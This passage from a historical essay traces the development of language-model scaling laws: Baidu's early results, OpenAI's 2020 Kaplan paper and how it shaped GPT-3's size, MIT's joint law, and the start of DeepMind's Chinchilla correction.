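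### Where the researchers went

Author lists show that several people moved from Baidu to other labs that worked on scaling. Amodei is on both Deep Speech 2 and OpenAI's 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Rewon Child, who co-authored a 2017 speech recognition paper with members of Baidu's Silicon Valley lab, is listed under OpenAI on that paper too. Heewoo Jun, an author of Baidu's 2017 scaling paper, also worked on OpenAI's follow-up of late 2020, which extended the laws to images, video and mathematics.

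Narang and Yanqi Zhou, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, later co-wrote Google's 2019 paper on its T5 language model. Hestness later co-wrote the paper on Cerebras-GPT, a family of language models that the chip company Cerebras released in 2023 and trained according to DeepMind's rule. In the 2019 sequel, Hestness and Diamos gave personal e-mail addresses while Ardalani still gave one at Baidu, which suggests that Hestness and Diamos had left the company or were about to.

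These moves make it likely that people at OpenAI and Google knew of Baidu's results from colleagues as well as from the paper. But we can't tell from an author list what anyone passed on, and the paper had been public since 2017, so people had little need to learn of the results privately.

### Why didn't Baidu build a large language model on the result?

Baidu eventually built large language models under the name ERNIE, but the very large ones came after OpenAI's GPT-3. No public document explains why Baidu did not try to build models that large in 2018 or 2019, so any explanation is conjecture.

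Office politics is one possible explanation. The journalist 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (roughly, "What did Anthropic's founder go through at Baidu?"), describes a rivalry between the academics in Silicon Valley and the engineers in Beijing who worked on search. According to this account, the two sides held an internal speech recognition contest. The Beijing team won narrowly, but its leader was forced out and Andrew Ng, who ran the American lab, took over the speech group. A company this divided might have had trouble supporting an expensive project from either side. But the contest took place years before the scaling papers, and the account doesn't connect it with any decision about language models.

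Cost probably mattered more. Baidu's own curves made language look like the worst place to spend money. Ten times the data would halve a speech recognizer's errors but cut a word-level language model's loss by only 14 percent. Hestness and colleagues concluded in 2019 that speech and image targets "may not be far out of reach", while the language targets would need significant innovation in spreading training over many chips. A manager who read that would have had good reason to choose speech. The departures cannot have helped either, since a project like this needs someone inside the company to argue for it.

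## What did OpenAI's January 2020 paper find?

OpenAI fitted its scaling laws for data, model size and compute to the transformer, which has since become the standard design for language models. Jared Kaplan, of Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, led the research with Sam McCandlish of OpenAI. They and their colleagues released the paper on January 23, 2020. Amodei guided the project throughout, according to the paper's list of contributions.

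### The models and the text

The group trained on WebText2, OpenAI's collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, as a simple way to find pages that people thought worth reading. The collection contained about 23 billion tokens, and the group set aside 660 million of them to measure the loss.

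The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. A typical run made 250,000 updates, each averaged over a batch of about half a million tokens. That makes 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the collection.

Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of their count. These were the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers the network can process. When they included the embeddings, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. Without them, nearly all the models fell on a single curve. (The choice made the laws look cleaner, but Pearce and Song later blamed it for much of the error in the allocation rule.)

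Loss can follow a single curve for model size only if the arrangement of the parameters hardly matters, and the group tested this. They held the number of parameters fixed and varied the number of layers, the width of each layer and other design features. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers. Only extreme shapes, such as a network with a single layer, clearly deviated from the curve.

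The type of network mattered more than its shape. The group also trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, which predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones. The finding about shape therefore applies to comparisons between transformers.

### Three laws

Each law describes what happens when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

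| Scarce resource | Law | Condition | Loss removed by ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample data, and training until the loss nearly stops falling | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | A large model, stopped when its loss on unseen text stops falling | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | The best model size for the budget, ample data and small batches | 11% | 1 million times |

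Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents are the main findings. The exponent for compute is the smallest because a lab has to split extra compute between a bigger model and more tokens.

The three laws rest on unequal evidence. The trend in compute spans eight orders of magnitude and the trend in model size six, but the trend in data spans only a little over two. The group measured the data law by training a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2. They also tried other kinds of curve, such as logarithms, but power laws fitted much better.

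The researchers also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text from the web. The loss was higher on these than on WebText2, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. This made the laws more useful to a lab, because an improvement measured on one collection carried over to others. The researchers were more cautious about whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

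### Size and data together

Real projects are often short of both parameters and text. For that case the group proposed a joint formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data, and N_c and D_c are constants. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, leaving the law for model size, and the first vanishes with an unlimited model, leaving the law for data. The group had a theoretical argument for the exact form but called part of it speculative, and relied mainly on the quality of the fit. Fitting all the runs together again gave an α_N of 0.076, but a slightly higher α_D of 0.103. The fit was excellent except for the smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 updates.

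For example, the formula gives a loss of 2.62 for a model with a billion parameters trained on a tenth of WebText2, or 2.3 billion tokens. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, reaches 2.54, only 3 percent lower. With unlimited text, the same increase in size would lower the loss from 2.32 to 1.95, or 16 percent. The loss improves so little on the limited text because the larger model overfits, meaning that it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text.

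In the formula, the overfitting penalty depends on N^0.74 / D, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much text to keep the penalty the same.

### Deriving the allocation rule

The joint formula shows how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. It doesn't show the cheapest way to reach a given loss, because a lab can also choose how long to train. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fitted another formula, for models with ample data that are still in training:

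L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates (adjusted to what the model would need with very large batches), N_c is 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c is 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training. The second is the remaining gap between the model's loss and that level, and it shrinks at the same rate for models of every size.

Suppose a lab wants a loss of 3.0. The formula gives these options:

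| Parameters | Loss with unlimited training | Updates needed to reach 3.0 | Compute, relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 million | 2.94 | 87,000 | 2.8 |
| 100 million | 2.80 | 17,800 | 1.1 |
| 145 million | 2.72 | 11,400 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 2.35 | 3,700 | 2.2 |

A larger model needs fewer examples to reach a loss of 3.0 because its eventual loss is much lower, so it passes 3.0 while its loss is still falling fast. The billion-parameter model needs about a fifth as many updates as the 100-million-parameter model. Every row uses the same batch size because the group found that the most efficient batch size depends on the loss and not on the size of the model. The billion-parameter model therefore also needs about a fifth as many tokens.

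However, each update of a larger model takes more compute, so the largest model does not use the least overall. The 54-million-parameter model is also inefficient, because it has to train until its loss is within 2 percent of the lowest it could ever reach, and those last improvements come very slowly. The group estimated that researchers usually trained to within 2 percent. Compared with that practice, training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping earlier would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

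A lab can find the best point to stop training by comparing two ways of using slightly more compute. Making the model 1 percent larger takes 1 percent more compute and reduces the first term by 0.077 percent of its value. Training 1 percent longer takes the same extra compute and reduces the second term by 0.76 percent of its value. At the best combination of model size and training time, the two reductions are equal, because otherwise the lab could lower the loss by shifting compute from one to the other. The second term must then be 0.077 / 0.76 of the first, or about a tenth. Whatever the model's size, a lab should therefore stop training when the loss is about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach.

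Because that proportion is fixed, lowering the loss by 1 percent means lowering both terms by 1 percent. With the fitted exponents, this takes:

- about 13 percent more parameters, because 1 / 0.077 is 13.0;
- a batch about 4.8 percent larger, because the efficient batch size grows as the loss falls;
- about 1.3 percent more updates, because 1 / 0.76 is 1.3.

Compute is proportional to the product of the three, so it rises by about 19 percent. Model size accounts for 13 of those 19 points, a share of 0.68, so it grows roughly as C^0.68. Its share is the largest because the loss is least sensitive to it, so a small improvement takes a lot of extra parameters.

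The paper puts the exponent from this kind of calculation at 0.71. The group also measured it directly by finding the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and drawing a line through those points, which gave 0.73. Since compute (C) is 6 × N × D, if model size (N) grows as C^0.73, the amount of data (D) grows as C^0.27.

The two results agree well, but they are not independent, because both use the same model of batch size. Nearly all the runs had used batches of half a million tokens, which wastes compute when a model's loss is still high. The group therefore replaced the compute each run had used with an estimate of what it would have needed with small batches. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, note that the exponent for model size was 0.88 before this adjustment. With that exponent, the best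 model for ten times the compute would be 7.6 times larger and need only 1.3 times as much data. The allocation rule was therefore much more sensitive to how the group handled its runs than the smooth loss curves suggest.

### Ten times the compute

Under the rule, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Most of the extra data goes into batches 1.7 times as large, and the number of updates rises by only about 7 percent. A lab with enough chips to process the larger batches in parallel could therefore train the bigger model without many more updates.

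The paper also gives starting values, so the rule can be turned into actual sizes:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.9 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 201 billion | 129 billion | 0.6 | 1.88 |

The first column shows the minimum compute, which assumes small batches. Training with the group's recommended batch size, a compromise between compute and time, takes about twice as much compute.

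Tokens per parameter fall by a factor of about 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the rule gives a model with more parameters than training tokens. The group had trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so every row after the first extrapolates to larger models.

The group estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss, so a lab did not have to hit the recommended size exactly. A smaller model also takes less compute to run after training, while a larger one needs fewer training updates. But this tolerance applies to a single compute budget. If the exponent is wrong, the error in the recommended size grows as compute increases and can eventually take a lab far outside that range.

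### Where the laws contradict each other

The group pointed out that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. To keep overfitting under control, data would have to grow with compute as about C^0.54, but under the allocation rule it grows with only half that exponent. At some point, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that the data law allows for that amount of text.

At 100,000 petaflop/s-days, for example, the compute law predicts a loss of 1.49. The allocation rule gives such a run about 450 billion tokens, and the data law predicts a loss no lower than 1.58 with that much text. The two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though Kaplan and colleagues warned that the compute and parameter figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

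They took the crossing as the latest point at which their laws must break down. They also conjectured that it might mark the limit of what transformers can learn from text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. That is close to DeepMind's later estimate of 1.69, but the two labs' losses are not directly comparable, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The crossing could also have meant that one of the fitted laws was wrong. It seemed very far off in 2020, but two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 6,800 petaflop/s-days, close to the compute at the crossing.

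The group had no theory to explain the scaling laws, and wrote that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws. They called the scaling relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious".

### What the paper took from earlier work

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" credits Banko and Brill, and another 2001 study of language models, with early power laws relating performance to the amount of data. It also credits Baidu's 2017 and 2019 papers, briefly but fairly, and notes the disagreement over how fast data should grow with model size. For a model ten times larger, Hestness and colleagues' curve for word models implies about 28 times as much data, while OpenAI's overfitting formula implies only 5.5 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Baidu researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss on a given dataset, while the OpenAI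 researchers asked how much data would keep the penalty for overfitting constant.

The paper also mentions parallels with a less famous work on dividing compute, Komatsuzaki's *One Epoch Is All You Need* (June 2019). Komatsuzaki, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that labs were wasting compute by showing language models the same text dozens of times, and that they should instead collect more text, use each piece once, and choose the model size to match. Komatsuzaki trained transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and worked out the range of training lengths for which each was the best choice. The ranges overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter, and Komatsuzaki recommended about 5.

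Komatsuzaki's fixed ratio of data to model size was an allocation rule, published seven months before OpenAI's. With a fixed ratio, model size and data both grow as C^0.50. DeepMind's 2022 rule has the same form, but its ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. Komatsuzaki tested only three model sizes and assumed that the ratio would stay the same for larger ones, so this was more a rule of thumb than a fitted law. OpenAI's rule was based on far more experiments, but its exponents were further from DeepMind's.

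### A joint law from MIT

The other important precedent came from a university. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published a formula for how error depends on data and model size together. Jonathan Rosenfeld, the first author, was a doctoral student at MIT, and the work became a chapter of his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021). The core of the formula is

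error = a / n^α + b / m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c sets the irreducible error. A further adjustment makes the error level off at random guessing when the model or dataset is tiny. OpenAI's joint formula had no irreducible term. DeepMind's 2022 formula, as Pearce and Song write it out, is the same sum of three terms that the MIT group had used.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. For each, they trained models at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and amount of data. They changed model size by factors of four, mostly by making layers wider or narrower, and halved the data repeatedly. With at most six adjustable numbers, the formula closely matched the results across each grid of combinations. When they predicted combinations left out of the fit, the average relative error was under 1 percent,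 with a standard deviation under 5 percent.

They then tried predicting large runs from small ones. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, they fitted the formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and at most an eighth of the data, then used it to predict the error of every combination larger in both respects. The relative errors of these predictions averaged 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. A similar test on Wikipedia text gave an average of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.7 percent. The predictions were poor when the small models did little better than guessing, because their results then contained almost no information about the trend.

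OpenAI's paper does not test prediction from small runs to large ones as systematically as the MIT paper does. The MIT test was not a true forecast, though, because the MIT researchers had already trained the large models and left them out of the fit.

The MIT group worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI. Its largest language model had 41 million parameters and was trained on about 100 million words, while OpenAI's had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on billions of tokens. The group also used the same training settings, such as the learning rate, at every size. This showed that the formula could work without compute-intensive tuning, but left open whether it would hold for models tuned separately at each size.

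Rosenfeld and colleagues had no separate law for compute either, though they came close to an allocation rule. They noted that training compute is proportional to m × n if the number of passes through the data is fixed, and derived the condition for reaching a given error with the least compute. They did not publish an exponent or test the result. With the constants they fitted to their largest text collection, the condition implies that model size grows as C^0.57 and data as C^0.43, which is closer to DeepMind's rule than to OpenAI's. But their two smaller text collections give 0.70 and 0.82 for model size, so a lab could not have planned a large run from these numbers.

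OpenAI therefore was not the first to find a joint law in model size and data, but it has a much better claim to the law for compute and to showing that such laws hold for language models, including those with more than a billion parameters.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its paper that the MIT paper appeared "after this work was completed". If that is literally true, OpenAI had its results by September 2019, four months before publication. The only evidence is the group's own word, and the reference list includes a paper from October 2019, so the group was still revising the text after the MIT paper came out.

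## What did OpenAI know before publishing, and did the law decide the size of GPT-3?

OpenAI's researchers probably had their main scaling-law results by September 2019, and the GPT-3 paper of May 2020 names the two researchers who applied them to GPT-3. Before 2019, people at OpenAI believed strongly in scale and had begun to measure some of its effects, but nothing public shows that they had a scaling law.

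### Belief before measurement

Amodei set out his view in an unpublished document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In the document, he argued that clever new methods matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and variety of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement, and a couple of ways to keep the numbers inside the network stable. The document was not specifically about language models, because OpenAI was also working on robotics and games.

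In Amodei's account, the document had no exponents, and its list didn't include the number of parameters as a separate item. It expressed a strong version of the belief that bigger is better, but nobody could have used it to choose a model's size.

The document's date is also uncertain. Amodei told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, "had just come out" when he wrote the document. Slides from Hot Chips (2024), a conference for chip designers, date GPT-1 to June 2018. Both memories could be right if by "come out" he meant that colleagues had the model working, since he also recalls Alec Radford building it in 2017. Amodei says that Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar argument, came out a couple of years after the document. Sutton published it in March 2019, which fits 2017 better than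 the summer of 2018. But all of this evidence relies on Amodei's memory, so without the document itself we can only say that he wrote it in 2017 or 2018.

Amodei had given Patel a longer history in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Shortly before OpenAI started, Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen in speech recognition was general. He says he then saw it in robotics and in Dota, a video game that OpenAI trained programs to play. GPT-1 convinced him that the pattern held for language too, because a model that had only learned to predict text needed little further training to do other tasks. He may well have plotted some of these results, but OpenAI hasn't published any such plots from 2016 or 2017.

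The earliest dated document is OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Amodei co-wrote and the company posted on May 16, 2018. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times. It added that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". That is close to a scaling law in words, but *AI and compute* measured only how much compute people were using and did not plot performance against it.

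OpenAI's fundraising plans are even weaker evidence. According to a timeline that OpenAI published in 2024 during its legal fight with Elon Musk, Musk told the company in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". But someone could want billions of dollars for computers without having fitted a scaling curve. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many emails that the lawsuit made public, but they are mainly between four of OpenAI's founders, Musk, Sam Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, none of whom co-wrote the scaling paper.

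### Two steps towards the law

Kaplan and McCandlish were already working on predictable training in 2018. That December, they published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* with Amodei and OpenAI's Dota team. The paper dealt with the batch, the group of examples a network processes before each update.

Each example in a batch gives a slightly different adjustment to the parameters, and the network uses the average. This average is noisy in a small batch, so doubling the batch makes each update much more reliable, but in a very large batch it is already accurate, and adding examples mostly wastes compute. The researchers found that they could use a quantity called the gradient noise scale to estimate the batch size at which this waste begins. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the adjustments divided by the squared length of their average.

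The estimate was right to within about a factor of ten, on tasks where the largest useful batch ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million. The trade-off between time and data also followed a simple formula:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates a run takes to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples it processes. S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each. A lab that wants to save both time and compute can choose the batch size at which S is twice S_min and E is twice E_min. OpenAI's 2020 paper calls this the critical batch size, and the factor of two affects what the paper's allocation rule implies for GPT-3.

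This was predictive knowledge, and OpenAI published it straight away. A lab can use it to train a given model efficiently, but not to predict how much better a larger model would be.

OpenAI published something closer to that in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. It had trained four versions, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and its paper plotted how well each predicted unseen web pages. Predictions improved with every increase in size. OpenAI delayed releasing the largest model until November, citing the risk of misuse, but the plot was public from February. It had only four points, spanning a 13-fold range in size, and OpenAI did not publish a formula for the curve.

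Kaplan and colleagues trained on WebText2, which expanded the GPT-2 dataset with links that Reddit users posted between January and October 2018, so the runs in the 2020 paper cannot have started before October 2018. If the work was complete when the MIT paper appeared in September 2019, as OpenAI's footnote says, the researchers finished those runs in less than a year. They could have made earlier fits using the GPT-2 dataset, but no published result comes from one.

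Amodei told Patel in 2026 that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he wasn't sure, and called it "a 50/50 thing", which seems to conflict with his claim that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017. He was answering a question about when AI would match a country of geniuses, so the even odds seem to be about where scaling would eventually lead. He could have trusted that the loss would keep falling and still doubted that this would produce a genius. The words "first saw" are harder to explain. The most natural reading is that he first saw precise curves for language in 2019, which fits the dates of the experiments.

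### What GPT-3 took from the laws

GPT-3 was a much larger version of GPT-2, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) has 31 authors, including all ten who wrote the scaling paper, and Amodei "designed and led the research".

The best evidence that OpenAI used the laws internally is the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions. According to the list, Kaplan and McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and "applied scaling laws to help predict and guide model and data scaling decisions". The list was written at the time, and 29 other people who knew the project put their names to it. But such lists are meant to share out credit, and the word "help" leaves open how much the laws decided.

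Brown and colleagues also describe particular choices that followed the earlier work:

- They trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual, and say they did so because of the scaling paper.
- They chose the number and width of the layers to suit the hardware, since the scaling paper had found that shape hardly affects the loss.
- They measured the gradient noise scale during training to guide the batch size, which rose from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest.

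The first choice was a big change from what other labs were doing, as these figures from the GPT-3 paper show. RoBERTa came from Facebook and T5 from Google.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 5,600 | 49 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 | 382 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 113 | 55 |
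| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |

RoBERTa-Large and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about the same compute, but OpenAI spent it on a model seven times as large.

OpenAI took a large risk on the biggest GPT-3 model. Big Technology (2025) reports that the company gave Amodei 50 to 60 percent of its compute for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern estimates that the training run cost about $5 million and notes that it used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Both cost figures can be right, because the project also included staff, failed runs and smaller models. Brown's group found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, but decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

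The scaling laws could reduce one part of this risk. GPT-3 used more than 200 times as much compute as the largest models in the 2020 paper, which had used roughly 14 petaflop/s-days each. The 2020 compute law implies a loss of about 1.8 for GPT-3's budget. Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations, though they thought the curve might be bending slightly. This was a good test of the law, but they did not publish a numerical forecast made before the run. OpenAI later published one for GPT-4.

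OpenAI could not use the scaling laws to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the loss was very predictable when he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it was hard to say when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Several GPT-3 researchers made the same point after moving to Anthropic, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). In 2020, Brown's group had called it "plausible" that learning from examples in the prompt would improve with scale, as the loss did, and built the model to find out. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect a lower loss, but was guessing that the lower loss would be useful.

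### Putting GPT-3's budget into the rule

Kaplan and colleagues give the best model size as

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C_min^0.73

where C_min is the minimum compute in petaflop/s-days, which assumes very small batches. Using GPT-3's 3,640 for C_min gives 1.3 billion × 398, or about 520 billion parameters. That is three times the size of the actual model.

But GPT-3 did not use very small batches. At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum compute, so C_min would be 1,820 and the best size about 310 billion parameters. GPT-3's real batches of 3.2 million tokens were in between. According to the paper's formula, the critical batch size for a model with a loss near 1.8 is about 13 million tokens. This puts C_min at roughly 2,900 and the best size at 440 billion. (Kaplan's group left embeddings out of their count, but for GPT-3 these come to less than half a percent of the parameters.)

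The paper gives two different starting values for its data rule. For a budget of one petaflop/s-day, one equation gives 40 billion tokens and a summary table gives 20 billion. The equation's own expression, 2C_min / 6N, works out at 22 billion, so the table is right and the 40 billion looks like a slip. It is safest to use neither value and instead divide GPT-3's total compute by six times the recommended model size, which gives 100 to 170 billion tokens, compared with the 300 billion OpenAI used.

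By this rule, GPT-3 should have been 1.8 to 3 times as large and trained on a third to half as much text. The paper also implies a second version of the rule, which gives very different numbers, so this mismatch doesn't by itself show that OpenAI ignored its own rule.

The 0.73 rule is the line fitted to the group's best models. The second version comes from their formula for the loss of a model still in training. According to that formula, a model with 156 billion parameters would reach a loss of 1.59 with unlimited training, and the most efficient point to stop is about 10 percent above that, at 1.75. Reaching 1.75 takes at least 336 billion tokens, which for a model of this size is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, GPT-3's budget. The best size for that budget is therefore about 156 billion parameters by the formula, compared with 520 billion by the 0.73 rule.

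| Batch size assumed | Fitted line: parameters | Fitted line: tokens | Loss formula: parameters | Loss formula: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 520 billion | 100 billion | 156 billion | 336 billion |
| GPT-3's actual 3.2 million tokens | 440 billion | 120 billion | 135 billion | 390 billion |
| Critical batch size | 310 billion | 170 billion | 97 billion | 540 billion |
| *GPT-3 as trained* | *175 billion* | *300 billion* | *175 billion* | *300 billion* |

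GPT-3 is smaller than every size given by the fitted line and slightly larger than every size given by the formula. The two methods have similar exponents, which is why Kaplan's group could say that they agree. But at one petaflop/s-day, the line gives 1.3 billion parameters and the formula about 0.6 billion, and the gap widens to a factor of three at GPT-3's scale. This disagreement is not surprising, because models of quite different sizes do almost equally well on the same compute budget, which makes it hard to find the exact best size by experiment.

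For the same reason, missing the recommended size would have raised GPT-3's loss only slightly. Even if the fitted line is correct, the paper's formulas imply that the loss was only 1 or 2 percent higher than the ideal model's. A team with any practical reason to build a smaller model could reasonably have done so.

OpenAI had practical reasons not to train a larger model. GPT-3's parameters fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the V100 chips that OpenAI used hold at most 32 gigabytes each, so the team had to split the model across many chips. A model with 520 billion parameters would have needed about three times as much memory. The team had collected 499 billion tokens of text and used less than half of its largest source, so a shortage of text was not the reason it stopped training at 300 billion tokens.

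The size may also have started as a round number. Brown and colleagues twice call the model "200B" in their paper, which looks like a leftover working name. Big Technology describes the project as a hundredfold jump from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, so that would give 150 billion. Both clues are weak, but people often choose a round target first and then check that it is reasonable.

The other seven GPT-3 models certainly did not follow the rule. OpenAI trained all of them on the same 300 billion tokens, including the smallest, which had 125 million parameters. Training the smallest took 2.6 petaflop/s-days, and for that much compute the fitted line gives a model with around 2 billion parameters. OpenAI wanted these models to show how performance changes with size, so it made sense to keep the data the same.

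The law therefore influenced GPT-3's size but did not determine it. It gave OpenAI a reason to make the model very large and train it on relatively little text. The final numbers are within the range the 2020 paper supports, but that range runs from 97 to 520 billion parameters, so something else must have decided the exact figure. Gwern, who had read the scaling papers, expected a model closer to 100 billion.

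### How long did OpenAI use the laws before publishing them?

OpenAI hasn't said when it chose GPT-3's size or started the final training run, but the run probably began no earlier than the summer of 2019. Most of the training text came from 41 monthly collections of web pages by Common Crawl, a non-profit, covering 2016 to 2019. Even if Common Crawl had made a collection every month from January 2016, the forty-first would be from May 2019, and OpenAI then had to filter the text and remove duplicates before training.

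The latest date is less clear. Brown's group tested GPT-3 on news articles from early 2020 and published their paper in May. The slides from Hot Chips date GPT-3 to March 2020, which might be when OpenAI finished the model or might be a mistake. The length of the training run doesn't help much either, because Brown and colleagues don't give the number of chips. If each chip sustained 30 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for a V100, a thousand chips would have needed four months and ten thousand only 12 days.

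The team must have chosen GPT-3's size before the training run, probably some months before, because it had to write software to split such a large model across chips. A decision in the second half of 2019 fits all these dates. The scaling paper came out on January 23, 2020, so OpenAI probably relied on the laws for about one to seven months before publishing them. The gap could have been close to zero if the team chose the size in January, or up to 15 months if Kaplan and McCandlish were already advising colleagues from their first runs on WebText2, which can't have begun before October 2018.

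Writing a paper and getting colleagues' comments can easily take that long, so the delay is poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding the laws. Some colleagues thought Amodei was too keen on secrecy, according to Big Technology, but four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, he put his name to a paper that explained the main reason for building it. Until the announcement in May 2020, other labs could read the laws but did not know that OpenAI had already bet much of its compute on them.

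## What did DeepMind's Chinchilla paper correct, and how long had DeepMind known?

DeepMind corrected OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. It found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues released this result on March 29, 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They had probably known it for three to nine months by then.

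A lab usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can afford to train its largest model only once. It therefore has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens before it starts, and a wrong choice is expensive.

### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

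One method kept the model sizes fixed and varied the length of training. The group trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule, a plan for shrinking the updates as training goes on, which ended when the run did. At 1,500 levels of compute, the group noted which run had the lowest loss, then fitted lines to the sizes and token counts of these winners. Matching the schedule to the run was important, because a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly raised the final loss. (OpenAI had used one schedule length for nearly everything, which contributed to its error.)

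Another method fixed the compute. The group chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one. Small models could train on a lot of text but lacked capacity, while large ones used up the budget after too few tokens. At each budget, the loss plotted against size therefore formed a valley, and the lowest point gave the best size. The group repeated this on two other datasets and found a size exponent of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

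The last method fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

This is the same sum that the MIT group used in 2019, with terms for irreducible loss, limited model size and limited data. As in OpenAI's derivation, the best split is the point where 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent more data lower the loss equally. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.50 if α and β are equal. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

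| Method | Size exponent | Data exponent | 80% range for size exponent | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sizes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 67 billion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.462 to 0.534 | about 61 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 40 billion |

Equal exponents mean that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, but its value depends on where the fitted lines lie. According to the fixed-size method, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and one with 67 billion needs 1.5 trillion, or 20 and 22 tokens per parameter. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what OpenAI used.

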